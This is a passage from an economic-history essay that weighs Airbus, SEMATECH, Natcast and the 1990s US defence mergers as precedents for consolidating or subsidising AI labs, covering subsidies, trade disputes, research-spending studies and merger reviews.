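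Both studies relied on guesses about costs that the makers kept secret. *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* (Irwin and Pavcnik, 2001; journal version 2004) instead estimated demand from the prices and sales of wide-body aircraft. It found that prices rose by 3% to 4% after the 1992 agreement limited subsidies, which fits a 5% rise in the makers' costs. If costs did rise that much, airlines had been getting most of the benefit of the subsidies. Other things also changed around 1992, including a slump in air travel, so the agreement may not have caused the price rise.

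They also predicted that the A380 could take up to 14.8 percentage points from the Boeing 747's share of the market for long-range wide-body aircraft, but would take even more from Airbus's own models. A manufacturer with a full range of aircraft partly competes with itself, and the A380's planners gave this too little weight. Airlines eventually preferred smaller twin-engine aircraft to both the A380 and the 747.

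The American case against Airbus is about profits and jobs. The Lexington Institute's *Study* points out that two of the three American makers left the airliner business after Airbus appeared, and that the US share of the market fell from 85% in the early 1990s to about 47%. The institute has received money from Boeing. Its figures show that Airbus took sales from American firms, but not that it drove both makers out of the business. Lockheed stopped making airliners mainly because it and McDonnell Douglas had built similar aircraft for a market too small for both.

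None of the studies supports merging the main competitors in an industry. The European firms joined forces because separately they hardly competed with Boeing, which gave airlines one more serious seller to choose from. A merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would leave customers with fewer sellers. Airbus is a better precedent for countries that lack a strong lab of their own, and people who call for an "Airbus for AI" usually use it that way.

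### What the governments wanted back

Until 2007, EADS had two chairmen and two chief executives, one French and one German in each role. The arrangement kept the governments content but made it unclear who was in charge. Streiff resigned after about three months, partly because he thought he had too little authority to reorganise Airbus. When the company planned 10,000 job cuts in early 2007, it delayed the announcement while the French and German sides argued over how to divide the work on its next airliner. Jacques Chirac and Angela Merkel discussed the plan in person.

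The states could also block a merger. In 2012 EADS and BAE Systems abandoned a planned merger when the British, French and German governments could not agree. Merkel's government was the main obstacle. The next year EADS changed its rules so that governments could no longer intervene so directly in management, though France, Germany and Spain together still own about a quarter of the company.

Congress has protected NASA's contractors in a similar way, but the Space Launch System did not need customers outside the US government, whereas Airbus had to sell to airlines that did not care where its factories were. Governments could make Airbus less efficient, but they could not make airlines buy a bad aircraft.

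### The subsidy dispute and the truce

In 2004 the United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about launch aid, and the European Union responded with a complaint about government support for Boeing. After years of hearings, the WTO found that launch aid, including the loans for the A380, had unfairly reduced Boeing's sales. It also found that Boeing had gained unfairly from NASA and Pentagon research money and from tax breaks in Washington state. The WTO allowed American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year in 2019, and European tariffs on $4 billion of American goods in 2020. The tariffs covered goods unrelated to aircraft, including wine, cheese and whisky.

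In 2021 the two sides suspended these tariffs for five years and promised to finance their aircraft makers on market terms. Shortly before the truce was due to end in July 2026, they extended it indefinitely, according to The Business Times' *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*. After a separate investigation, Donald Trump decided that month not to impose new tariffs on aircraft and parts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. holds off new tariffs on commercial aircraft imports* (2026).

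The dispute continued after the extension. On 29 June, four days after the EU approved the extension, the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, announced a €3 billion loan package for Airbus, its largest corporate loan ever. Boeing asked the US government to obtain the terms. In late October Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said he still had no details despite several requests and warned of a possible breach of the 2021 agreement. The bank replied that it had lent on normal market terms, according to wallstreet-online's *Verstoß gegen Einigung?*. That would mean a private bank would have charged about the same for the same risk, which outsiders cannot check without seeing the contract. The tariffs were still suspended when Greer gave his warning.

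### The joint fighter that failed

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017 to replace their fighter jets, and Spain joined later. In 2019 Airbus and Dassault, the French maker of the Rafale fighter, agreed that Dassault would lead on the new fighter and Airbus on the drones flying with it and the "combat cloud", a network connecting them all. The partners expected to fly a demonstrator in 2026.

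France and Germany abandoned the joint fighter in June 2026. Airbus and Dassault had quarrelled over management, work shares and intellectual property. Spain's entry made the dispute worse, because Airbus then represented two of the three countries, while Dassault insisted on real control of the fighter. Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, blamed the companies and said that the founders had paid too little attention to organisation and contracts, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes*.

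Defence24's *France buries FCAS and moves alone on Rafale’s successor* puts more weight on the countries' different needs. France wanted an aircraft that could carry its nuclear missile and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany needed neither. This explanation is at least as convincing as Pistorius's, because France left an earlier European fighter project in 1985 over similar differences and built the Rafale alone. Dassault also had less reason to compromise, since it believed it could make a fighter without partners. In 1970 no Airbus partner could expect to make a large airliner alone, and airlines in every country wanted much the same thing.

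Space War's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040* reports that the French defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, put the investment over eight years at 2.5 billion and told parliament that almost all of it would remain useful. She had an obvious reason to say so, but the work on stealth and engines does not depend on the partnership. Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026) reports that France now plans a national fighter that would fly conventional missions by 2040. Dassault's chief executive says it would cost well below €50 billion. The partners are still working together on the combat cloud.

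Germany plans to choose its next step by March 2027. It could form a new European partnership around Airbus or join the Global Combat Air Programme of Britain, Italy and Japan, which aims to have a fighter in service from 2035. On 30 November 2026 the chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the Global Combat Air Programme one of two alternatives, according to Yeni Şafak's *Merz says Germany, Italy will discuss sixth-generation fighter jet program* (2026).

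Airbus's German works council opposes joining it, because a latecomer would have little say over the design. El Español's *Los empleados de Airbus se revuelven contra la idea de que Alemania* (2026) reports that the council wants a German-led aircraft and thinks a prototype could be ready in 2032. The council's members have jobs at stake, but its point about latecomers is reasonable. Britain had little influence over the A300's design after it left, even though a British firm made the wing.

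### The space merger

Airbus, Thales and Leonardo announced in October 2025 that they would combine their satellite businesses, in a plan called Project Bromo. Airbus would own 35% of the new company and the other two 32.5% each. It would have about 25,000 staff and yearly sales of around €6.5 billion. It would not make rockets, so it would compete with only part of SpaceX's business.

Bromo resembles a merger of leading AI labs more than the original Airbus did, because it would remove a competitor within Europe. Airbus is the main European rival of Thales Alenia Space, a satellite maker that Thales and Leonardo own together. OHB, a smaller German satellite maker, says the merger could harm its supply chain and is considering legal action if the EU approves it, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Konkurrenz für Musks SpaceX*. The merging companies reply that they need to be larger to compete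 with foreign firms. This argument is plausible for large commercial satellite networks but weaker for European military and scientific satellites, because governments often prefer European suppliers for these and would have fewer to choose from.

Euractiv's *Fusion des géants européens du spatial* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, praised the plan in September 2026, before the companies had submitted it to the Commission's competition officials. The competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said that political support did not suspend the rules. Von der Leyen's praise has made it harder for the officials to reject the plan, but they may still demand concessions such as the sale of some businesses.

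France's conditions are that the company keep its activities in Europe, preserve jobs and protect critical technology. France also wants legal guarantees for defence secrets. Preserving jobs is hard to reconcile with large savings, because a merged company usually saves money by closing duplicate sites and cutting staff.

In late November, Leonardo's chief executive, Lorenzo Mariani, said the partners had almost agreed on how to govern the company, according to La Verità's *Leonardo presenta il nuovo super jet delle Frecce Tricolori*. Boursorama's *Paris pose ses conditions à la coentreprise satellitaire Bromo* reported that the partners expected to sign a framework agreement and notify the EU in early December 2026. They plan to separate the businesses' accounts from January 2027 and transfer the work that summer.

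## SEMATECH, 1987 to 1996, and its successors

In 1987, 14 American chip makers founded SEMATECH, a consortium for research on manufacturing. Their cooperation was more limited than that of the European aircraft makers, who designed and sold their airliners together. SEMATECH did not design chips, and its rules barred it from selling them.

### The Japanese lead and the law on joint research

American firms invented chips, but by 1986 Japanese firms were selling more of them. The Americans were still good at design but had fallen behind in manufacturing. In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, recalls that American plants got 80% to 90% of their wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) safely to the end of the production line, while Japanese plants got 98%. With the same equipment, Japanese plants also produced two to three times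 as many wafers in the same time.

In the late 1970s Japan's government backed joint research by rival chip makers. Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003) notes that people in both Japan and the United States thought this had helped Japan catch up, though some later accounts disagree. American firms were afraid to do the same because of antitrust law. Moore says they hardly dared to discuss their technical problems with each other except at certain conferences.

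Congress reduced that risk with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Courts now had to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against any harm to competition and could not treat it as automatically illegal. Firms that registered a venture with the government owed only actual damages if they lost an antitrust case, instead of the usual triple damages. The Act did not protect joint production or agreements on prices.

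The chip makers then asked the government for money. Their case became much stronger in 1987, when the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the industry's decline could threaten national security. Congress agreed to match the members' contributions with up to $100 million a year for five years, which gave SEMATECH an annual budget of about $200 million. Clark McFadden, who chaired the discussion where Moore spoke, doubted that the firms would have formed SEMATECH without the government. He thought its involvement made most companies feel they could not risk being left out.

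Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and lent engineers to the consortium's site in Austin, Texas. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that about 220 of the 400 technical staff were on loan, for six months to two and a half years. Only American-owned firms could join, and in 1988 SEMATECH turned away Japanese companies with American operations. Its members could still form their own partnerships with foreign firms.

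### From shared methods to better machines

SEMATECH first planned to run two production lines in Austin, using memory chip technology from IBM and AT&T, and to develop better manufacturing methods for all its members. The plan went badly. Some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. Most saw their production methods as a competitive advantage and were unwilling to show rivals the best ones. The consortium also found that it could learn little about mass production without running a factory at full volume, which it could not afford. It had no full-time chief executive until Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel, took the job in 1988.

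The members had fewer secrets to protect about the machines they bought. Many American toolmakers were small firms with a single product, and they were losing ground to Japanese suppliers. SEMATECH could test a new machine once for all its members, tell the maker what was wrong with it and help pay for improvements. By 1991 about $130 million of its $233 million budget went to projects with equipment makers, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. SEMATECH also taught suppliers quality control and worked out the full cost of owning a machine, including breakdowns.

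According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80% of the research money went to projects meant to produce something usable within one to three years. The change of course is a warning for anyone who wants a "SEMATECH for AI", because a frontier lab's training methods are at least as valuable to it as production methods were to a chip maker.

The change did not save GCA, a Massachusetts company that made steppers, the machines that project circuit patterns onto wafers. GCA sold the first commercial stepper in 1978 but lost its lead to Nikon and Canon. SEMATECH paid for improvements and bought GCA's machines, and the new model was technically competitive. Chris Miller explains in *Chip War* (2022) that chip makers were already used to other suppliers' steppers and did not want to depend on a company that might not survive. GCA's owner closed it in 1993.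 SEMATECH's members had reasons to want an American stepper maker, but each also had to keep its own factories running, and the consortium could not make them buy GCA's machines.

### Who left, and who complained from outside

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three had joined to develop processes for more advanced chips, and they objected that it had become a source of grants for equipment companies.

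Smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford SEMATECH's fee or spare their best engineers for a year. A company with $50 million in chip sales would have paid the $1 million minimum, or 2% of its sales, while a company with $3 billion would have paid the $15 million maximum, or 0.5%. Small firms would probably also have had little say in the research. Moore was disappointed that almost no new American firms joined, even though many chip companies started up in those years.

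Outsiders were angriest about members' early access to new machines. At first, a toolmaker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Taxpayers were therefore paying half the cost of giving 14 mostly large firms an advantage over their smaller American competitors. The toolmakers disliked the rule too, because it reduced their sales. SEMATECH suspended it in late 1991 but let members order new machines first, which still put them six to nine months ahead. It also dropped a rule that had kept its technical knowledge exclusive to members for two years.

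Members got early access because firms would have been tempted to stay out and let others pay if non-members could get everything at the same time for free. A consortium may have trouble keeping members if it shares everything immediately, but it has a weaker claim on public money if it keeps its results to itself.

### Did members spend more on research, or less?

Irwin and Klenow tested two hypotheses about SEMATECH's purpose. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, firms underinvest in research that also benefits their rivals, and SEMATECH commits them to funding more of it together, so members' total research spending should rise. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members had been duplicating each other's research, and SEMATECH lets them do it once, so their total spending should fall even though they learn as much as before.

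The difference between commitment and sharing matters for public policy. Irwin and Klenow argued that commitment can justify a subsidy, because firms will not pay for enough of this research themselves. Sharing saves the members money, so they should be willing to do it without a subsidy.

They described the sharing case with a simple formula:

effective research = own research + (1 + λ) × θ × S

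S is the total that members pay in, λ is the government's matching rate (1 if it matches every dollar), and θ is how useful a dollar of SEMATECH's research is to a member compared with a dollar of its own. If 14 members of equal size each pay 1% of their sales, S is 14% of one member's sales, and a full government match doubles the total to 28%. If θ is 0.1, SEMATECH's research is worth 2.8% of sales to each member. A member could then cut its own research by that amount, pay its 1% fee and still save 1.8% of sales, even though a dollar of SEMATECH's research is only a tenth as useful to it as a dollar of its own.

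Irwin and Klenow studied what SEMATECH's members did, using the 1970 to 1993 accounts of 71 American firms whose main business was chips and related devices. The sample included only six of the 14 founding members, because chips were not the main business of companies such as IBM and AT&T. Irwin and Klenow compared members with non-members and allowed for each firm's usual level of research, its age, its spending the year before and conditions across the industry.

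| Measure | Members, before and after SEMATECH | Non-members, before and after | Estimated effect of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending as a share of sales | 10.5%, 11.4% | 7.4%, 11.3% | Down 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points |
| Return on sales | 23.7%, 30.6% | 15.6%, 18.6% | Up 5 to 7 points |
| Return on assets | 28.3%, 28.1% | 17.6%, 19.0% | Up 2 to 5 points |
| Investment as a share of sales | 17.1%, 15.6% | 10.0%, 7.3% | No clear effect |
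| Yearly growth in labour productivity | 9.6%, 13.1% | 9.2%, 8.9% | Too imprecise to tell |

Members' research spending rose, but less than non-members' did. Irwin and Klenow took a reduction of about 1.4 points as typical and calculated that without SEMATECH the members in their sample would have spent roughly $300 million more on research in 1991. They concluded that the evidence favoured sharing. The estimated gain in return on sales is several times larger than the research saving, so most of the gain probably had another cause.

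The method has limits. Firms chose whether to join, and those that joined may have differed from the rest in ways that changed over time. The comparison also cannot show whether SEMATECH affected non-members. Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 current and former members how SEMATECH had affected their total research spending, but only five replied. Three said it had made no difference, and two said it had let them spend less.

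### The reanalysis

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. The published table had swapped the figures for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. In one of the main estimates, a reduction of 1.04 points should have been 0.01. The sample was also a poor match for the industry, since 12 of the 71 firms did not make or design chips. All six SEMATECH members in the sample were broad chip manufacturers, and only five non-members were similar.

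When Flamm and Wang restricted the original data to the broad manufacturers, they could not distinguish SEMATECH's effect on members' research spending from zero. When they added more specialised chip makers, they found a clearer reduction, at least when they gave larger firms more weight. They then added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998, but this made the estimates less precise, perhaps because SEMATECH's work had changed so much over those years. They concluded, with strong reservations, that SEMATECH had reduced the spending somewhat.

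They also argued that even a reliable estimate would not settle which hypothesis was right. Suppose two firms each need to do the same $60 million of preliminary work before they can start on their own products, and neither product would earn back that much. If they split the preliminary work, both may go ahead, so sharing raises total research. Joint commitment can reduce spending when firms learn little from each other's research, because much of each firm's gain would have come at the others' expense and they may agree to do less. This objection is convincing because Irwin and Klenow's test depends on SEMATECH's research being a substitute for the members' own, and nobody has shown that it was.

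A subsidy may be justified even without spillovers to rivals. A firm that makes chips cheaper usually cannot charge each customer the full value of the improvement, so it may do too little research.

Albert Link, David Teece and Michael Finan calculated the members' rate of return on a sample of projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993, based on what members said the results were worth. This measures SEMATECH's work more directly than a firm's total research budget does. But the companies had never kept consistent records of the benefits, so some of their answers were little better than guesses. The study counted benefits as zero when a company would not give a figure, which probably made the return look too low. It did not estimate the return to the public. Intel's own estimate, which has similar problems, was that better production had saved it $200 million to $300 million, for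 an investment of about $17 million a year.

In his 1996 thesis, John Horrigan looked at how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results, rather than relying on members' opinions. Companies that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained noticeably, but specialised chip makers such as Intel gained little. Non-members also seemed to benefit somewhat, so some of the results probably spilled over to them.

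### What else explains the recovery

American chip makers regained much of their lost market share in the early 1990s. Their profits had started to recover in 1988, when SEMATECH was barely running, so it cannot have caused the start of the recovery. Irwin and Klenow name three other causes, which they think may account for most of it:

- In 1986 Japan agreed to stop its firms selling chips abroad below cost and to help foreign makers sell more in Japan. The agreement made memory chips more expensive, which helped chip makers but hurt American computer companies.
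- The dollar lost about half its value against the yen between 1985 and 1988, so American chips became cheaper compared with Japanese ones.
- Processors became more important than memory chips. Japanese firms were strongest in memory, and Intel had largely given it up for processors.

SEMATECH has a better claim to some credit for the equipment makers' recovery. Moore points out that their market share started to recover around the time the consortium's work with them took effect. In a 1991 survey by Congress's auditors, executives of member firms said SEMATECH had led them to buy more American equipment. But the weak dollar also helped the equipment makers, and steppers, the most important part of the business, never came back to the United States on a large scale.

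### Who ended the subsidy

Congress renewed the funding after the first five years. In mid-1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up its federal subsidy by fiscal 1997, and the payments ended in 1996 after totaling about $850 million. Moore says that the industry decided not to ask for more, which surprised people in Washington, where "programs seem to have a life of their own". Flamm and Wang describe the decision as mutual. Irwin and Klenow mention reports that both sides had understood from the start that a successful SEMATECH would lose its funding after ten years, so the industry may have given up less than Moore suggests.

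Either way, it is an unusual case. SEMATECH's members did not fight for their subsidy, whereas NASA's contractors and their supporters in Congress twice saved the Space Launch System. By 1994 the members were making good money, and each sold mostly to private customers. SEMATECH's work was in one city, and no large workforce depended on it. The members also wanted to work with foreign companies, which was easier without American taxpayers paying half the bill. But the chip makers were not politically weak. Their trade association had also campaigned for the agreement with Japan.

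Moore defended the subsidy by saying that Intel alone now paid more tax every quarter than the government had spent on SEMATECH. This comparison proves little, because Intel might have done just as well without SEMATECH. Better evidence of SEMATECH's value is that members kept paying after the subsidy ended, and paid more than before. Flamm and Wang regard this as the only certain evidence. It shows that members found the later work worth the money, but not that the earlier work needed public money.

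In 1995 the members began a project with foreign firms to prepare for larger, 300-millimetre wafers. Toolmakers could not afford to develop separate machines for every size, so the whole industry had to switch at about the same time. But some toolmakers complained that SEMATECH had pushed them to invest before chip makers were ready to buy. In April 1998 SEMATECH set up a subsidiary for international work, and the two merged in January 2000, according to *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors*. The new organisation, International SEMATECH, had 13 members, five of them foreign. It later took public money again, when New York state offered large subsidies that drew it to Albany. It wound down in the mid-2010s.

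### Natcast and the second attempt

Congress tried again in August 2022 with the CHIPS and Science Act. Most of the money was for factories, but $11 billion was for research, and the Act required the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC) as a consortium of government and industry. *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024), from the think tank IFP, urged the centre to take on long-term problems that no company had a reason to solve alone. For example, it could test new materials that chip makers refuse to try in commercial factories for fear of contaminating their production lines. The paper warned that established firms might otherwise turn the centre into a subsidy for research they already planned. It suggested modelling the centre on Imec, a Belgian research centre where chip makers, toolmakers and universities work together on projects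 that can last more than a decade.

The Department of Commerce decided that an independent non-profit should run the centre. Natcast, founded in 2023 for this purpose, received awards worth up to $7.4 billion. About $6.3 billion of that was in a long-term agreement, according to a department press release. Natcast signed up 200 companies and universities as members. It chose sites for research and design, and awarded $825 million for a facility in New York state where members could work with the most advanced chip-printing machines.

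In August 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary under President Trump, cancelled the arrangement. A federal agency may set up a corporation to do its work only if a law specifically allows this, and Lutnick (2025) argued that the CHIPS Act did not. The department had written a 250-page guide for Natcast's founders, including draft bylaws that they adopted almost unchanged. Lutnick also accused the Biden administration of filling Natcast with its former officials and of restricting what the next administration could do. The department and Natcast had signed an agreement on 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office, that limited the government's right to cancel.

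Natcast (2025) replied in a letter to its members that it was nonpartisan, that volunteer trustees from industry oversaw it, and that the department approved its budget and the release of major funds. The letter answers the charge that nobody supervised Natcast, but not the legal argument, which was serious because the department had gone a long way towards creating the organisation itself. But the department cancelled the agreement on its own authority, after consulting the Justice Department, and no court had ruled against Natcast.

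The complaint about staff is harder to judge. A former adviser to the commerce secretary signed Natcast's founding papers, and its chief executive had led the department's industry advisory committee. People who designed a programme often know best how to run it, but officials who expect to work for an organisation have a reason to give it generous terms. Lutnick offered no evidence that this had happened.

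Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September 2025. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) puts the closing costs at $64.1 million and reports the loss of at least two years of planning. Natcast closed so quickly partly because nearly all its money came from one department, whereas SEMATECH's members had paid half its costs from the start and could take over the rest. Natcast's members had joined less than a year before it closed and had hardly begun to use it.

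The department then took what Zhang (2025) calls a "venture-capital approach" to the money. It invited proposals on a wide range of technologies and has since made awards to companies in return for shares. By mid-2026 it had awarded $900 million to three companies, including $500 million to SandboxAQ for using AI to find new materials for chip making. In July it announced plans to give seven more companies $874 million, and NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026) reports plans announced in October to give another four up to $389 million. Shares let taxpayers profit if the research succeeds, but they also give the department a financial interest in firms whose rivals may apply for the same money. SEMATECH also favoured certain firms, its members, but any large American chip maker could join.

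The law still requires the Commerce Department to establish the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC). Under a charter from April 2026, the department will run the NSTC itself. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that by May Commerce had not discussed the plan with the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, which are all supposed to take part. In August GAO recommended that Commerce produce a detailed plan and timetable within a year, and Commerce agreed.

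## The US defence mergers, 1993 to 2001

Unlike SEMATECH's members, many American defence companies merged outright in the 1990s, and the Pentagon, their main customer, encouraged them to do it.

### Falling orders and the "Last Supper"

American defence spending peaked in 1985 and then fell for more than a decade. The Federal Trade Commission (1997), one of the two federal agencies that review mergers, told Congress that the defence budget had by then shrunk by about 35% after inflation. Spending on weapons and equipment had fallen further, from about $125 billion a year to $44 billion.

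Contractors had expanded in the early 1980s because they expected orders to keep growing, and they now had far more capacity than they needed. This spare capacity raised the price of many weapons, rather than lowering it as in most industries, because the Pentagon based those prices on its suppliers' costs. If a factory costs $100 million a year to keep open and makes 100 aircraft, each aircraft carries $1 million of that cost. If orders fall to 25, each carries $4 million. Two rivals with half-empty factories may each wait for the other to leave the market, whereas a merged company can close one factory and move its work to the other.

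In 1993 the defence secretary, Les Aspin, and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the largest contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. Perry urged them to combine into a few larger companies. He reportedly warned that budget cuts would endanger at least half of the makers of combat jets, missiles and satellites in the room. *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020), the most detailed economic study of the mergers, quotes the newspaper report of this warning. Norman Augustine, the head of Martin Marietta, called the dinner the "Last Supper", and the name stuck.

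Perry reportedly said that the Pentagon expected companies to go out of business and would "stand by and watch". WBUR's *The Last Supper* (2023) points out that he and Aspin did more than that. In 1994 John Deutch, Perry's successor as deputy secretary, told Congress that the Pentagon saw consolidation as "inevitable and necessary". By then the Pentagon was also helping to pay for the consolidation.

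### What the Pentagon paid and what it saved

GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1997) explains that the Pentagon had always paid its share of the cost when a contractor reorganised internally. In July 1993 the Pentagon announced that it would do the same after mergers. A merged company could charge the cost of closing a plant, moving equipment or laying off staff to existing contracts whose price depended on its costs. An official first had to find that the merger would probably save the Pentagon money overall or preserve an essential capability.

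Some members of Congress disliked paying companies to merge. A 1994 law required a senior official to certify, from audited figures, that the expected savings exceeded the costs. For mergers after September 1996, Congress generally wanted savings of at least twice the costs.

By late 1997, according to GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998), the Pentagon had paid $315 million towards seven mergers and acquisitions and claimed savings of $2.46 billion. That is almost $8 saved for every dollar paid. A year earlier, GAO had reported $1.93 for five deals. The merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta explains much of the increase, because the Pentagon had already counted $1.4 billion in savings from it but had paid only $50 million of the $406 million it expected to pay. By the Pentagon's projections, the final return on all seven deals would be nearer $5 for every dollar.

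Even that may be too high, because companies credited mergers with cuts they would have made anyway. Lockheed Martin attributed the loss of 1,153 support jobs at its missile and space business in 1995 to the merger, but Lockheed had forecast before the merger that the business would shrink by 849 people that year. GAO thought this could have inflated the savings by $170 million. Most of the claimed savings were also costs that companies expected to avoid, which do not appear in their accounts, as GAO had explained in 1997. Still, GAO was satisfied that the reorganisations had cut the companies' costs by hundreds of millions of dollars. The seven merged businesses reported eliminating about 18,000 jobs, according to GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1998).

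GAO could not establish how much of the saving reached the Pentagon through lower prices. In an example from Martin Marietta, the Navy paid $1,270,524 each for 25 pieces of test equipment before an acquisition and $1,246,230 each for 25 more afterwards, about 2% less. The company admitted that more practice at making the equipment and changes in its other business had also affected the price.

Delays probably let the companies keep some of the savings. They took an average of 21 months after announcing a merger to include the savings in the overhead rates they used to price new contracts. In the meantime, the Pentagon awarded them more than 600 fixed-price contracts and contract changes, worth about $3.9 billion. Its officials could have added a clause letting them reopen the price later, but rarely did. One official who used such a clause got $1.8 million back on a $48.5 million howitzer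 contract.

### The largest mergers

About fifty mergers had taken place by March 1998, and the defence industry was more concentrated than it had been in more than half a century, according to GAO's *Defense Industry Consolidation* (1998). Carril and Duggan identify four mergers that mattered most. The table gives each company's share of all Pentagon contract spending before and after.

| Merger | Announced | Completed | Shares in 1990 | Combined company's share in 2000 |
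|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northrop and Grumman | March 1994 | May 1994 | 1.1% and 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Lockheed and Martin Marietta | August 1994 | March 1995 | 3.0% and 2.7% | 11.4% |
| Boeing and McDonnell Douglas | December 1996 | August 1997 | 1.8% and 6.4% | 9.4% |
| Raytheon, Hughes Aircraft and the defence business of Texas Instruments | January 1997 | December 1997 | 3.2%, 2.6% and less than 1% | 5.0% |

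Lockheed Martin's share grew so much partly because it and its predecessors also bought other companies, including the electronics company Loral in 1996. The five largest contractors received 21.7% of the Pentagon's contract spending in 1990 and 31.3% in 2000, and four of the five in 2000 were products of these mergers. These figures understate the industry's concentration because they include everything the Pentagon buys, from fuel to medical services. The number of prime contractors for fixed-wing aircraft and tactical missiles fell by two-thirds between 1990 and 1998.

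The antitrust agencies imposed conditions on some of the mergers. Lockheed and Martin Marietta were competing to build a $22 billion satellite system to detect missile launches, and each had an exclusive agreement with one of the two best makers of the sensors. The Federal Trade Commission allowed the merger but barred the merged company from enforcing those agreements. Both sensor makers could then work with other bidders, and new teams formed to compete with Lockheed Martin.

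The Federal Trade Commission let Boeing buy McDonnell Douglas without conditions after interviewing more than forty airlines and examining hundreds of boxes of documents. It found that the two companies were developing fighters and helicopters for different missions, and that the Pentagon planned no purchases for which they were likely to compete. McDonnell Douglas had also just been eliminated from the competition to build the next big fighter, the Joint Strike Fighter. The commission's reasoning was sound for planned purchases, but the commission gave little weight to aircraft that nobody had thought of yet.

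### Why the government opposed Lockheed Martin's next purchase

In July 1997 Lockheed Martin agreed to buy Northrop Grumman for about $11.6 billion. The Justice Department sued to block the deal in March 1998, with the Pentagon's support. It was the largest merger the federal government had ever challenged, according to the department's *Justice Department Goes to Court to Block Lockheed Martin's Purchase of Northrop* (1998). The combined company would have received almost 28% of the Pentagon's budget for procurement and research.

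The government had three main objections, which the Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* sets out:

- The merger would create monopolies in five kinds of electronic equipment, including the airborne radar that gives early warning of attack and systems that warn pilots of approaching missiles. It would also reduce the number of companies able to make advanced combat aircraft from three to two. The other one, Boeing, was Lockheed's partner on almost every such aircraft then in production.
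- Northrop supplied radar, sonar and other parts for ships and aircraft that Lockheed's rivals built. After the merger, Lockheed could refuse to sell to those rivals or charge them more, and it could choose its own parts over better ones from outside.
- A Northrop subsidiary, Logicon, tested and evaluated Lockheed's products for the military. Lockheed would therefore have been judging its own work and would have had access to confidential information about its competitors.

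The companies offered to sell businesses worth up to $1 billion. They argued that they would then account for less than a quarter of the government's purchases of defence electronics, according to CNN Money's *Lockheed calls off merger* (1998). But their share of all defence electronics was a poor measure of competition in a market with only two suppliers, because the Navy could not replace a radar with a sonar. The government wanted Lockheed to sell nearly all of Northrop's defence electronics businesses, which were Lockheed's main reason for wanting the company, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998). Lockheed abandoned the deal in July 1998.

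The lawsuit stunned the companies, which the Pentagon had urged to merge five years earlier. William Cohen, the defence secretary by then, said the deal's problems had grown out of the earlier consolidation. Each merger had left fewer independent suppliers, so the next one was more likely to remove the last competitor in some market. The Pentagon was also poorly placed to foresee this. GAO told Congress in the month of the lawsuit that the department had made slow progress in learning about the smaller firms that supplied its main contractors.

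### Did the Pentagon cause the mergers?

*The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) notes that explanations of why the Pentagon now struggles to buy weapons on time and at a reasonable price usually start with the 1993 dinner. The timing seems to fit, since the top five contractors' share of spending was roughly flat for nine years and began to rise quickly in 1994. Spending had been falling since 1985, so budget cuts alone cannot explain the timing of the largest mergers.

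But American companies in many other industries were merging in the 1990s too. Hensel (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Patterns in Defense Industry Consolidation*, found that the frequency of defence mergers followed the number of mergers in the whole economy more closely than it followed Pentagon spending. *Competing Explanations of U.S. Defense Industry Consolidation in the 1990s* identified dates when trends in the defence industry and in defence spending changed abruptly, and found that they roughly matched the dates of abrupt changes in the wider economy. It concluded that economy-wide forces had driven the consolidation, largely independently of Pentagon policy.

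Some large deals also came before the dinner. Hughes bought the missile business of General Dynamics in 1992, and Martin Marietta agreed to buy General Electric's aerospace business that November. The restructuring payments were probably too small to persuade companies that had no other reason to merge. The Pentagon expected to pay $856 million for the seven deals GAO examined, while Lockheed Martin would have paid $11.6 billion for Northrop Grumman alone.

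But neither study shows that the Pentagon was unimportant. A count of mergers gives the purchase of a small parts maker the same weight as the merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta. And even if the merger wave had other causes, the companies still needed the Pentagon's consent, because the antitrust agencies gave great weight to the opinion of the Pentagon, their main witness. Most likely, falling orders and a general enthusiasm for mergers led the companies to merge, and the Pentagon largely decided how far they could go.

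### How Carril and Duggan measured the effects

Economists often measure the concentration of a market by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 on this index, and a market with 100 equal firms scores 100. If two firms with shares of *a* and *b* merge and nothing else changes, the index rises by:

(*a* + *b*)² − (*a*² + *b*²) = 2*ab*

For two firms with 10% each, this is 20² minus twice 10², or 200 points.

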